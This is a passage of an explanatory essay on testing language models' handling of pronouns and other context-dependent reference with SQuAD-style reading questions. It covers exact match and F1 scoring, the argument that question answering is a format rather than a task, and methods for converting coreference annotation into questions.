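# Reading-Comprehension Questions as a Test of Whether Language Models Understand Context-Dependent Reference

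## Context-dependent reference and the SQuAD reading test

Context-dependent reference is the use of an expression whose referent (the thing it refers to) can be identified only from the surrounding text or situation. Examples are "she", "the bird" and "her mother", whereas a name like "Marie Curie" mostly doesn't depend on context. Nearly every text longer than a sentence relies on such expressions, and a reader who loses track of who "she" is will soon have trouble following the rest.

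Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to interpret expressions whose reference depends on context. Researchers can test how well a model does this by giving it a passage, asking a question whose answer depends on what such an expression refers to, and comparing its answer with a person's. The usual template is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which a group at Stanford University released in 2016. Many later reading tests use its format and scoring rules.

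### Kinds of reference

Pronouns are the plainest case. *QUOREF* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a set of reading questions about reference, gives an example from a film plot in which Anna and Declan find "the three van thieves" going through Anna's luggage, and then "Declan fights them". Linguists call "them" an anaphor, an expression that a reader interprets through an earlier one, and "the three van thieves" its antecedent. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing.

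Like pronouns, definite noun phrases such as "the bird" or "her mother" can refer to something mentioned earlier. In another of the plots, Hippolyta has a daughter, Princess Diana, and "Diana defies her mother". The reader has to work out that "her" refers to Diana and then remember that Diana's mother is Hippolyta. Definite noun phrases are a less reliable sign of such reference than pronouns, though. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that more than half of the definite noun phrases in newswire text do not refer back to anything, often because the text is mentioning the thing for the first time. Some pronouns don't refer to anything either, like the "it" in "it is raining". Collecting test questions by searching a text for "the" and "it" will therefore produce many that don't test context-dependent reference.

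Bridging is reference that depends on a relation the text leaves unstated. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a speaker mentions going to a superb restaurant and adds that "the chef had just opened it". The pronoun "it" corefers with the restaurant, while "the chef" corefers with nothing earlier, but readers understand it as the restaurant's chef because restaurants have chefs.

Longer texts often contain chains of expressions that refer to the same thing. In one of Dasigi and colleagues' plots, a group of friends keeps a toucan and nicknames it "Amigo", the authorities come for "the bird", and Liz hides "him" in her dress. All four expressions refer to one animal, and to name the character in Liz's dress, a reader has to trace "him" back to the nickname.

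All of this linking takes place inside the text. Matching "them" with "the three van thieves" does not connect either phrase to anything in the world, and here it could not, since the thieves exist only in a film. Jurafsky and Martin separate the two tasks using a discourse model, a mental record that a reader builds while reading, with an entry for each person or thing the text introduces. In their usage, a mention refers to an entry in that record, and matching the entry to a real individual is a separate task called entity linking. A reader can see that "Washington" and a later "it" refer to the same place without knowing whether that place is the state or the capital.

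Formal semanticists, by contrast, use "reference" for the relation between a phrase and the real thing, so the claim that a model "handles reference" can mean that it tracks this relation or that it links phrases within a text. SQuAD-style reading questions test the links within the text. If the question is whom Declan fights, the right answer is another phrase from the passage.

### How SQuAD works

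Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, started with the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles ranked highest by PageRank, which scores a page by the links it receives from other pages. They chose 536 of these at random and extracted 23,215 paragraphs of at least 500 characters from them. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the shortest span of text that answered each one. Answering a question by selecting a span is called extractive question answering. The interface showed workers a reminder to use their own words and blocked copy-and-paste from the paragraph.

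The workers wrote 107,785 questions. For a paragraph about rain, for instance, one worker asked "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted the word "gravity". Rajpurkar and colleagues kept a fifth of the articles out of the training data, half for development and half for the final test. At least two more workers marked an answer to each question on those articles, so each of these questions has three or more reference answers.

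There are two ways of putting a model through this test, and they produce rather different kinds of answer. The older one is to train the model for the task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, give a recipe that is easy to follow. BERT is a pretrained model: it has already learned from books and Wikipedia, by guessing words that the researchers had masked. To fine-tune it, that is, to train it further on examples of one task, they feed it the question and the passage as one sequence. For each token *i* (a word or a piece of a word) BERT computes a vector, a list of numbers, written T_i. Fine-tuning adds just two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at token *i* is

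P_start(i) = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j)

The dot product S · T_i gives each token a raw score, and the rest of the formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The same formula with E in place of S gives the probability that the answer ends at a token. A span from token *i* to token *j* has the score S · T_i + E · T_j, and the model answers with the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Training runs through the questions three times, and each step adjusts S, E and all of BERT's existing parameters to raise the probability of the correct start and end.

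A model of this sort can answer only in the passage's own words, and it has no separate step for working out what "them" refers to. If the tokens of "the three van thieves" score highest for a question about Declan's fight, either earlier stages of the computation carried information from "them" back to that phrase or a cruder cue happened to point to it, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

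Researchers can test a chat model without training it, by giving it the passage, the question and an instruction and reading its output. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro this way and had them fill in a form with two fields, an identifier and the extracted answer. They first piloted several versions of the instruction, some written by people and some optimised by software, and kept the one that did best. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, let their models reason step by step before answering. A prompted model writes its answer, whereas a fine-tuned BERT selects a span of the passage, and SQuAD's scoring rules date from a time when models selected spans.

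### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores, one of which is exact match. The official script, which has a copy on the model- and data-sharing platform Hugging Face, first puts the model's answer and the reference answer into lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the two strings are then identical and 0 otherwise. A Stanford course handout illustrates how strict this is with the answer "Einstein", which scores 0 when the reference answer is "Albert Einstein".

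F1 measures how far the words of the two answers overlap, whatever their order. Precision is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the model's. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a question has several reference answers, the script scores the prediction against each one and keeps the highest score. It then averages these scores over all questions and multiplies by 100.

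For the question "Who does Declan get into a fight with?", the reference answer is "the three van thieves". The script drops "the", which leaves three words. If the model answers "van thieves", the strings differ, so exact match is 0. Both of the model's words occur in the reference answer, so precision is 1. Two of the reference answer's three words occur in the model's answer, so recall is 2/3. F1 is (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8.

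Another paragraph from the same collection is about tzykanion, a Byzantine form of polo. According to the paragraph, Emperor Basil I "excelled at it" and Emperor Alexander died of exhaustion while playing. Suppose the question is which emperor excelled at tzykanion, the reference answer is "Emperor Basil I", and the model answers "Emperor Alexander". Exact match is again 0. One of the model's two words, "emperor", is in the reference answer, so precision is 1/2; recall is 1/3. F1 is (2 × 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.4.

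A model that followed the pronoun correctly but dropped a word gets the same exact match score as a model that named the wrong man, and the wrong name still gets an F1 of 0.4 because both men were emperors. A model that made this kind of mistake on every question would average an F1 of 40 out of 100. This defect is more serious in a test of reference than in a general reading test, because the wrong candidates come from the same passage and are quite likely to share a title or surname with the right one.

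The opposite error also occurs when the reference answer is "Amigo" and the model answers "the toucan", which identifies the right animal but scores 0 on both measures. Onishi (2020), in *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension*, describes exact match as string matching, and neither score depends on where in the passage the answer appears. If a passage uses "the king" for two different kings, an answer taken from either mention earns full marks.

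Chat models make matters worse because they paraphrase. Sekharan and colleagues give the example of a SQuAD question about the travelling salesman problem whose shortest reference answer is "round trip through all sites in Milan". A model could correctly reply "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan". This reply would score 0 on exact match. Its F1, by the official script's rules, would be 0.57 against the closest of the three reference answers. Against the shortest alone, it would be 0.4, the same as in the Emperor Alexander example.

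Ho and colleagues measured how well exact match and F1 agree with human judgment. They collected 1,288 answers by eight prompted models to questions from four extractive tests, including Quoref, and marked each answer correct or incorrect by hand. The correlation with these human verdicts averaged 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Using another language model as the judge gave a correlation of 0.85. Some of the disagreement comes from answers such as "38 years" where the reference answer is "38". Prompted models can vary their wording, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for a BERT-style model that can only copy from the passage. Three of the four tests also have little to do with reference in particular.

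### What SQuAD's questions require

SQuAD was not made to test reference, but Rajpurkar and colleagues, who created it, checked how much of it does. They took 192 questions, four from each of the 48 development articles, and labelled by hand the kinds of reasoning each one needs. A question could fall into more than one category. In 64.1% of the questions, the sentence with the answer has a different syntactic structure from the question, and in 33.3% the question uses a synonym for a word in that sentence. Matching the two takes some knowledge of the world in 9.1%, and 6.1% are ambiguous or have an answer that the labellers disagreed with.

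The relevant category is multiple sentence reasoning, which covers anaphora and any other case where the reader has to combine several sentences. It accounts for about 26 of the 192 questions (13.6%).

Even that probably overstates the number of questions that test reference. The SQuAD paper's example asks what collection the V&A Theatre & Performance galleries hold. The passage has a sentence about the galleries opening and a later one that begins "They hold the UK's biggest national collection". "They" is an anaphor, but a model that ignored it and looked for a sentence with "hold" and "collection" would still find the answer.

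Another of the paper's results fits with this. A fairly simple model, a logistic regression over features such as shared words and grammatical paths, found the sentence with the answer 79.3% of the time but reached an F1 of only 51.0. The paper concluded that most of the difficulty lay in finding the exact span within the sentence. Three years later, Dasigi and colleagues reviewed SQuAD and its successors and judged that very few of the questions required a reader to track an entity over any distance.

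### Where the scores stand

In 2016 that logistic regression was well short of the human F1 of 86.8. The gap did not last. Stanford runs a public leaderboard for SQuAD 1.1, the corrected version of the original set, and for SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer. These are its figures on the hidden test questions:

| Test | Who answered | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
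| SQuAD 1.1 | Human baseline | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | BERT, several models combined (October 2018) | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | ANNA, from LG AI Research (July 2021) | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Human baseline | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | IE-Net, from Ricoh (June 2021) | 90.9 | 93.2 |

These systems' scores do not show that they read better than people do. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the human baselines were measured. For SQuAD 1.1, Stanford scored one crowdworker's answers against those of two others, which probably makes the baseline too low. The workers earned nine dollars an hour and had about 24 seconds per question. Rajpurkar and colleagues themselves found that most human "errors" came from including or leaving out an inessential phrase, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for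 "monsoon trough". A model can learn from tens of thousands of training examples where annotators tend to cut a phrase, while a person new to the task has to guess.

The newest results support this. Sekharan and colleagues ran 10,000 public SQuAD 2.0 questions through several models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an exact match of 85.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.7, both close to the human baseline, although that baseline comes from the hidden test questions rather than the public ones. Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, scored 71.4 when prompted and 94.2 after one round of fine-tuning on 87,000 SQuAD questions. The fine-tuning probably taught Llama SQuAD's conventions for how long an answer should be and when to give none, rather than making it a better reader than Claude.

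The overall score also doesn't rank the two prompted models consistently. Gemini leads by a point and a half on exact match. Sekharan and colleagues had a separate language model judge the answers that failed exact match. When the judge compared those answers with the reference answers, Claude moved ahead, 92.8 to 91.7. When it checked them against the passage, both models scored 98.0. The judge accepted 95% of the answers that exact match had marked wrong when Claude answered answerable questions. One model's judgment doesn't prove these answers were right, but it suggests that much of the remaining difference between strong models on SQuAD is in how they word their answers.

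If 13.6% of the questions involve anaphora or several sentences, a system could get all of those wrong and the rest right and still have an exact match of 86.4, four points above the human baseline on SQuAD 1.1. The 13.6% is based on 192 questions, so it could easily be off by five points in either direction, and no real system fails so neatly. Still, an exact match in the mid-eighties could come from a model that follows every pronoun but gets phrase boundaries wrong, or from one that hardly follows pronouns at all.

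## Deciding whether question answering is the right format

A SQuAD score is a poor guide to how a model handles pronouns because the questions in SQuAD have little in common besides their form. *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that question answering is a format, a way of posing a problem to a machine, just as classification is, and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a task in its own right. "What is 2 + 3?", "What's the fastest route to the hospital?" and "Who killed JFK?" share little beyond being questions. Saying that a model is good at question answering therefore means little without saying what the questions were about.

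By 2019 researchers had published so many of these datasets that some in the field were tired of seeing "yet another QA dataset". Gardner and colleagues didn't share the complaint, but they thought anyone building a test in this format should be able to say why, and they proposed a way to check.

### Could a number replace the question?

A researcher can check whether question answering is the right format by imagining every question in the dataset replaced with an integer id. If the problem stays essentially the same, it doesn't require understanding the questions, and another format will usually work better.

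Gardner and colleagues' extreme case is sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Some researchers pose it as the question "What's the sentiment?", but the question never changes, so a single number could replace it. A less obvious case is WikiReading, a dataset in which a system reads a Wikipedia page and fills in a database slot, such as a person's occupation. A researcher could write a question for each slot, but a model with enough training data would memorise which slot goes with which string of words. Adding several wordings per slot wouldn't help, since the model could memorise all of them. Gardner and colleagues would call this slot filling, even when it is phrased as questions.

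Their example of a dataset that passes is CLEVR, whose questions about images are generated by a program from a grammar. The questions are hardly natural, but they combine their parts in many ways (such as the colour of the cube behind the large sphere). Giving each combination its own number would discard the structure that lets a model handle a new combination of familiar words. Whether a person would phrase the question that way doesn't matter for this criterion.

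Gardner and colleagues admit that the line is fuzzy. In their later survey *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) treat the criterion as a matter of degree: replacing the question is easy for sentiment, doable for "When was X born?" and difficult for open-ended questions. They add that some datasets that do badly by this standard have still been useful.

An experiment from 2017 comes close to carrying out the swap. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, worked on relation extraction, which means pulling facts such as who married whom out of text. They paid crowdworkers to write question templates like "Who did X marry?" for each relation. One template serves every person in the database, so about $1,250 bought them templates for 120 relations and, from these, over 30 million examples. They then trained versions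 of the same model that received either a question, the name of the relation, or only an indicator such as "R17". These are the F1 scores:

| What the model received | Known relations, new entities | Relations absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator (such as R17) | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Name of the relation | 89.6 | 33.4 |
| Question, in several wordings | 89.4 | 39.6 |

On familiar relations, the numeric indicator worked as well as the question. On new relations it was useless, because the model had never learned what that indicator stood for, whereas it could still use the words of a new question. So whether an indicator can replace a question depends on the training data as well as on the question, and an indicator is enough only when the list of things to ask is fixed. Gardner and colleagues treat this experiment as a special case, but it is probably the main case for anyone testing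 a model on new kinds of questions.

### Applying the criterion to pronouns

Gardner and colleagues do not apply their criterion to reference, so what follows extends their argument. In the paragraph about the Byzantine game tzykanion, Emperor Basil I "excelled at it". The pronoun's position in the text can replace the question "What does 'it' refer to?" The position is also more precise, since a paragraph may contain several instances of "it" and the question doesn't specify which one. By the criterion, then, this is mention linking, the task of matching an expression to an earlier one, and the question form adds nothing.

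Some questions don't mention the pronoun at all, such as "What is the Byzantine name of the game that Emperor Basil I excelled at?" To answer, a reader has to find the sentence about Basil, notice that the game appears there only as "it", work out what "it" refers to, and then give the Byzantine name rather than some other description of the game. No position in the text captures all of that, and a list of ids would need one for every question. Quoref collects questions of this kind.

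The second kind of question also requires the model to understand the question itself, so a model can fail it even after resolving the reference correctly. A model that answers "polo", for example, may have traced the pronoun correctly but overlooked the words "Byzantine name". A model can fail a linking item in fewer ways, so linking items are better for finding out which pronouns a model gets wrong. The second kind is better for finding out whether a model can use a reference to find other information, which is mostly what readers do with references.

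Chat models complicate this a little because they take instructions in words. A researcher can still run a mention-linking test by marking the pronoun in the passage and giving the same instruction every time.

### Questions that people would really ask

Gardner and colleagues accept three reasons for using the question-answering format. The first is to meet an information need, as when somebody types a question into a search engine. The second is to probe how well a system understands a text or image. The third is to transfer what a model has learned on one task to another, which they expect to work only in limited cases.

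Some researchers think question answering is the right format only when people ask questions because they need the answers. Questions from real users show what people want from these systems, and Gardner and colleagues agree that they avoid some of the biases of questions written for a dataset. On this view, the question about Basil doesn't belong in a test, because anyone who had the paragraph would just read it.

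Rogers and colleagues build their survey around this distinction between information-seeking and probing questions, and they give several reasons not to rely on information-seeking questions alone. Search queries are a narrow sample of what people ask in a day. By one estimate, nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions, a dataset drawn from Google searches, are ambiguous. Users also tend to keep their queries simple because they don't expect a search engine to handle complicated ones, so a researcher would find few difficult references in a search log. And the same question can be of either kind. "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" is in SQuAD, a probing dataset, but a college applicant might well ask it.

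For reference, though, the strict view is useful because it draws attention to follow-up questions, where people who want to know things use pronouns all the time. In an example from the survey, "Where did Einstein die?" becomes "Where did he die?" later in a conversation. The pronoun is in the question and its antecedent is in the earlier conversation, so shuffling the questions would spoil them. For QuAC, a dataset of such conversations, one crowdworker asked questions about a topic and another, who had information the first lacked, answered them. This is about as close as a test of reference gets to ordinary use, but the person building the test can't decide which pronouns turn up or how hard they are.

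Most tests of reference within a passage will be probes, and using question answering for these needs a different justification. Gardner and colleagues think the format is justified when experts would be too expensive, or when no fixed scheme of labels covers what is being studied. Compared with summarisation, it also lets a researcher ask about many points in the same passage and score the answers more easily.

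### Everything as a question

*Ask Me Anything* (Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues, 2015) argues that "most, if not all" tasks in language processing can be cast as question answering. Translation becomes "What is the translation into French?", and resolving a pronoun becomes "Who does 'their' refer to?" Kumar and colleagues designed a single network for all kinds of tasks but trained it separately for each one, so nothing it learned about sentiment could help it with pronouns. On bAbI, a set of artificial stories, it scored 99.9% on basic coreference and 99.8% on a harder version. They warned that a model that shows an ability on artificial stories may lack it on real text.

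McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, trained one model on ten tasks at once, all phrased as questions. They reasoned that a question describes a task in ordinary language, so a model that understands such descriptions might handle a new task if its description resembles familiar ones. Their results give some evidence for this. After training on sentiment questions that named the labels "positive" and "negative", the model did nearly as well when the researchers changed these to "happy" and "angry", because it had learned to copy its answer from the question. Even a question that seems replaceable by a number can therefore help the model if it lists the possible answers.

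The scores on the ten tasks are less encouraging. The best jointly trained version did worse on seven of them than copies of the same model that each learned a single task. One of the seven was pronoun resolution, tested with Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and two candidate antecedents where grammar alone doesn't show which one is meant, such as "Joan made sure to thank Susan for the help she had given". The joint model got 48.4% of these right and the single-task one 52.4%. With only 82 questions and two candidates for each, both results look like guessing. McCann and colleagues showed that pronoun resolution can be posed as a question, but asking it that way didn't help their model answer correctly.

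### Does a shared format carry skills between tasks?

Because of these results, Gardner and colleagues doubted that a shared question format would help unless two tasks were very similar. For other tasks, they preferred a common component for reading the text and a separate output component for each task. Their example of success was the relation extraction experiment, which they describe as the transfer of a model trained on SQuAD. But Levy and colleagues borrowed only the design of a SQuAD model and trained it on their own questions, so the transfer was from some relations to others.

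A year later, in *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) trained one model on eight datasets in four formats: extractive, multiple choice, yes/no, and answers in the model's own words. They called the boundaries between these formats artificial, since the reasoning a question requires is much the same in each. On 12 datasets not used in training, the model averaged 60.7, while versions trained on a single format averaged between 24.2 and 45.8. Some of this gap arises because a model trained on one format may be unable to produce the answers another requires. The version trained only on yes/no questions can't name a character, so it scored 1.7 on Quoref.

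The combined model beat every single-format version on nine of the 12 datasets. Two of the three exceptions were Quoref and a set of altered Quoref questions, the ones that are about reference:

| Training format | F1 on Quoref |
|---|---|
| Extractive only | 64.7 |
| Own words only | 68.2 |
| Multiple choice only | 67.9 |
| All four formats | 63.5 |

Khashabi and colleagues explain such exceptions by saying that a specialist does better when its training data closely resembles the test, as SQuAD resembles Quoref. But the extractive specialist, which had trained on SQuAD, did not do best. Perhaps training on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, made both lower-scoring models decline to answer too often, though Khashabi and colleagues did not test this. All of these models scored far below the 86.1 of the best system trained on Quoref's own data. The mixture also did not help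 much with pronouns in another test. After further training on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style problems, the combined model scored 85.7% and an ordinary model of the same size 84.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Khashabi and colleagues credit their gains to a coherent choice of tasks and note that earlier mixtures of very different tasks had brought none, which is close to what Gardner and colleagues had predicted. Instruction-following models are harder to reconcile with Gardner and colleagues' argument. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets, with each task phrased as an instruction, and it improved substantially on many types of task left out of the training. In their own version of the swap, they replaced the training instructions with a label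 naming the task and dataset, and the model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, just as Levy and colleagues' model had with its indicators. The instruction training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, so the doubts raised in 2019 may have been fair for the models available then.

Pronouns were again an exception. Instruction training improved scores on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tests written as unfinished sentences. Wei and colleagues argue that a language model already completes sentences, so an instruction adds little useful information.

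It is also unclear how closely such models attend to their instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, gave models a few examples of a task with either a proper instruction or an irrelevant sentence about cooking bonito flakes. The models learned equally fast either way, including on Winograd schemas. The model with the broadest instruction training was more sensitive to meaning, at least when it had no examples to learn from. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, reduced task definitions to the list of possible answers or removed them entirely, and models trained this way did almost as well. But their prompts still contained worked examples, from which a model can often infer the task, whereas Wei and colleagues' prompts had none. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a model trained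 on a wide range of user-style instructions. Without the full definition, its score on tasks that call for a written answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

The doubt about transfer has not held up as a forecast. Chat models take every task as text and reply in text, and the best of them do well on SQuAD with only a written instruction. The size and variety of their training seem to have made the difference. Questions played no special part, since instructions work as well. The rest of the argument still holds. If a model accepts any task as a question, its success at answering questions is even less informative about how it handles pronouns than it was in 2019.

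### Inference and expert annotation as alternatives

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For the tzykanion paragraph, the hypothesis might be "Emperor Basil I excelled at tzykanion". Gardner and colleagues recommend question answering over this format in almost all cases. Any inference item can become a question with the answer yes, no or maybe, but turning a question into an inference item loses information. A question and its right answer are easy to turn into a true hypothesis, but someone also has to write false ones, and careless wording can give these away. A right answer is also weaker evidence of understanding, because a model that guesses between yes and no will be right half the time.

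But their advice predates chat models, and it rested partly on how easily researchers could score extracted spans. F1 is a poor measure of answers that chat models phrase themselves, but a verdict on a fixed hypothesis is still easy to mark. For a small test of a chat model, where the author can write a plausible wrong antecedent for each item, inference is a better option than Gardner and colleagues suggest.

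Offering candidates will probably change the score, though. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, gave RoBERTa the same Winograd schemas, such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset," in six different ways. The model scored 67% on the test questions when it judged each candidate separately as true or false, and 86% with the best methods that had it compare the candidates and choose the likelier one. The test had only 146 questions, and results varied a good deal between training runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. But if two research groups posed the task differently, a gap of this size could easily be mistaken for progress in understanding pronouns.

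The other alternative is to have experts mark every referring expression in a text and link those that corefer. Gardner and colleagues consider a fixed scheme like this the natural choice where it captures the phenomenon cleanly, and they list coreference among the usual examples. The case for questions is therefore weaker here than for reading in general. It now rests mainly on questions being cheaper to produce, since any fluent reader can write one without learning the scheme, and on their covering references that the scheme leaves out.

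Annotation shows exactly which link a model got wrong, and it covers pronouns that no question writer thought to ask about. But it also requires the model to find the expressions. In *Are Large Language Models Robust Coreference Resolvers?*, Le and Ritter (2023) prompted instruction-following models to do coreference on annotated texts and got better results than existing systems that learn without labelled examples, but the approach seemed to depend on a good separate mention detector. A model can do badly on an annotation test because it missed the phrase "the three van thieves" or marked it without "three", even if it could easily say whom Declan fought.

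## Obtaining questions about reference from annotated text or from writers

Researchers can get questions about reference in two main ways. They can take texts in which experts have already marked the expressions that corefer and write a program that turns the marks into questions, or they can pay people to read new passages and write questions about them.

Converting existing annotation into questions costs little, yields tens of thousands of them, and records which anaphor and antecedent each one involves. But many converted questions read badly, and they cover only the references that experts marked under the annotation guidelines. Writers can work on any text and ask about references outside those guidelines, but hiring them costs more, and a model can answer some of their questions without resolving a reference.

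### Converting annotated text

Most conversions of annotated text into questions start from OntoNotes, a collection of documents in which experts have grouped expressions that refer to the same thing into clusters. Researchers usually take the English version from the CoNLL-2012 competition, which has 2,802 training documents in seven genres, including news, telephone conversations and the Bible.

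Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, show the procedure on a Bible passage. One sentence reads "The angel also held a large chain in his hand", and a later one reads "The angel tied the dragon with the chain for 1000 years". The annotators put "a large chain" and "the chain" in the same cluster. The first stage of the conversion has four steps:

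1. Pick an anaphor, here "the chain", and use its sentence as the query, with a tag before and after the anaphor.
2. Take as the answer the closest antecedent that is not a pronoun, here "a large chain".
3. Throw the item away if the anaphor and the answer are the same words.
4. Use the whole document as the passage.

This produces a statement with one phrase marked. By Gardner and colleagues' criterion, answering it is still mention linking, because the tags identify the expression to look up and the rest of the query is copied from the passage.

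In the second stage, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues turned the statement into a question using BART, a text-generating model that other researchers had trained to write questions. BART hides a noun phrase and writes a question that the phrase would answer. Hiding "the chain" gives "what did the angel tie the dragon with for 1000 years?" The program keeps the question only if the annotators linked the hidden phrase to an earlier one, and it then replaces the answer "the chain" with the antecedent, "a large chain". The question no longer contains the anaphor, so a model has to find the right sentence, identify "the chain" as the answer there, and go back to where the chain first appears.

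The first stage turned the CoNLL-2012 training documents into 89,403 statements. The second stage produced only 18,906 questions, because BART could not write a usable question for every statement.

The main weakness of converted questions is their answer key. A model that answers "the chain" gives the answer most people would give, but it gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67 because the answer on file is "a large chain". Another converted passage begins "My mother was Thelma Wahl" and later mentions that she was at Huntingdon because she needed care. The generated question is who was at Huntingdon, and the answer on file is "My mother". "Thelma Wahl" is at least as good an answer, but it scores 0 on both measures. Accepting every expression in the cluster wouldn't help, because the cluster contains "My mother" and three uses of "she" but not the name. Anyone who uses converted questions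 as a test, rather than as training data, should check the answers first.

Annotation projects also differ in how much of an expression they mark. In an example from Porada (2025), *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, one collection marks only "man", while the OntoNotes rules would mark "a young man of large fortune from the north of England". Scored against the longer answer, a model that replies "a young man" gets an F1 of 0.36, although it has identified the right person. The same model could therefore get different scores on two converted tests only because the annotators followed different rules.

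### Coreference and ellipsis as question answering

Some of the first conversions of annotated text into questions were meant to improve coreference systems, not to test understanding. *CorefQA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) built a better system for finding coreference clusters by treating the problem as reading comprehension.

Their system first scores every stretch of up to ten tokens on how likely it is to be a referring expression, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For each expression *i* it keeps, it builds a query by marking *i* in the sentence that contains it. It then reads the query together with the passage and scores other expressions as answers. In their example, many people are poisoned by gas, and "They" did not know how to protect "themselves". The query for "They" has two correct answers, "many people" and "themselves". If a candidate does not refer to anything, or nothing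 else corefers with it, the query has no answer, much like the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

Coreference runs both ways, so the system also builds a query for *j*, checks whether *i* comes out as an answer, and averages the two scores:

s_a(i, j) = ½ [s_a(j | i) + s_a(i | j)]

Here s_a(j | i) is the score of *j* as an answer to the query about *i*. The final score for the pair also takes in s_m, the score for being a referring expression in the first place:

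s(i, j) = λ [s_m(i) + s_m(j)] + (1 − λ) s_a(i, j)

The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. Running both queries for every possible pair would take far too long, so the system keeps at most 50 candidates per query.

This arrangement can recover expressions that the first step missed. If it missed "many people" and "They" but found "themselves", the query for "themselves" can still retrieve the other two, but if it missed all three, the cluster cannot be recovered.

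CorefQA scored 83.1 on the CoNLL-2012 test, compared with the previous best of 79.6. The score averages three measures of how well a system's clusters match the annotators'. Wu, Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on the development documents, where the full system scored 83.4. It scored 82.7 without prior training on Quoref and 83.1 without prior training on SQuAD. Replacing the question-answering step with an older method, which compares pairs of expressions only at the end of the computation, lowered the score by more than eight points, to 75.0. The question format probably helps because the model reads the anaphor's own sentence and the rest of the passage together from the start.

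Aralikatte, Lamm and colleagues (2019), in *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering*, applied the same idea to ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words that the listener can recover from the context. One kind is sluicing, as in "The whole thing worked out. I don't know how, but it did", where the second sentence becomes the question and the first becomes the answer. Another is verb phrase ellipsis, which leaves out a verb and what goes with it, as in "You either believe Seymour can do it again or you don't". Aralikatte and colleagues also converted coreference annotation, making one question for each marked expression in a sentence, which gave them about 153,000 training questions from OntoNotes.

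A BERT model trained only on sluices raised the best F1 from 70.0 to 85.1, and one trained only on verb phrase ellipsis raised it from 72.9 to about 76.4. Mixing in other training data brought these to 86.0 and 78.7. For sluices, the best mixture contained only the two kinds of ellipsis. For verb phrase ellipsis, it contained all the data, including SQuAD, but the gain of about two points amounts to fewer than two of the 78 test questions. Joint training also caused errors. Sluices stand for whole sentences, and the jointly trained model sometimes answered with a whole sentence where only a verb phrase was missing, such as "it shot upward" for "shot upward".

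Both studies benefited a lot from the question format but little from SQuAD itself. This fits Gardner and colleagues' expectation that a shared format transfers skills only between very similar tasks.

Scores on converted questions are not comparable with ordinary coreference scores. Aralikatte and colleagues point out that conversion makes the problem harder, because the model has to name one particular antecedent when any member of the cluster would otherwise do, but also easier, because the expression to resolve is marked. They gave an established coreference system the same markings and compared it with their own on the OntoNotes questions that the established system could handle. The established system scored 75.9 and theirs scored 72.1. On a small set of annotated Wikipedia articles, theirs scored 69.2 and the established system 43.6.

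Converted questions also inherit the imbalances of the texts. In OntoNotes, female pronouns are half as common as male ones, and Aralikatte and colleagues' model found the antecedent of "he" and "his" 20% more often than that of "she" and "her", which they attribute to the imbalance. A researcher who wants equal numbers can sample the same number of male and female pronouns before converting them, which is much easier with annotated text than with a crowd of writers.

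### Prompt templates for chat models

A chat model needs no training for the task, so conversion comes down to filling in a template. Porada sets out four of them, using the sentence "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen":

| Template | What the model receives | What it has to return |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | The sentence with "it" marked, and a question about what "it" refers to | A phrase in its own words |
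| Question with marked candidates | The same, with brackets around "The bee" and "the flower" | One of the bracketed phrases |
| Multiple choice | The marked sentence and three options: the flower, the bee, no antecedent | The letter of an option |
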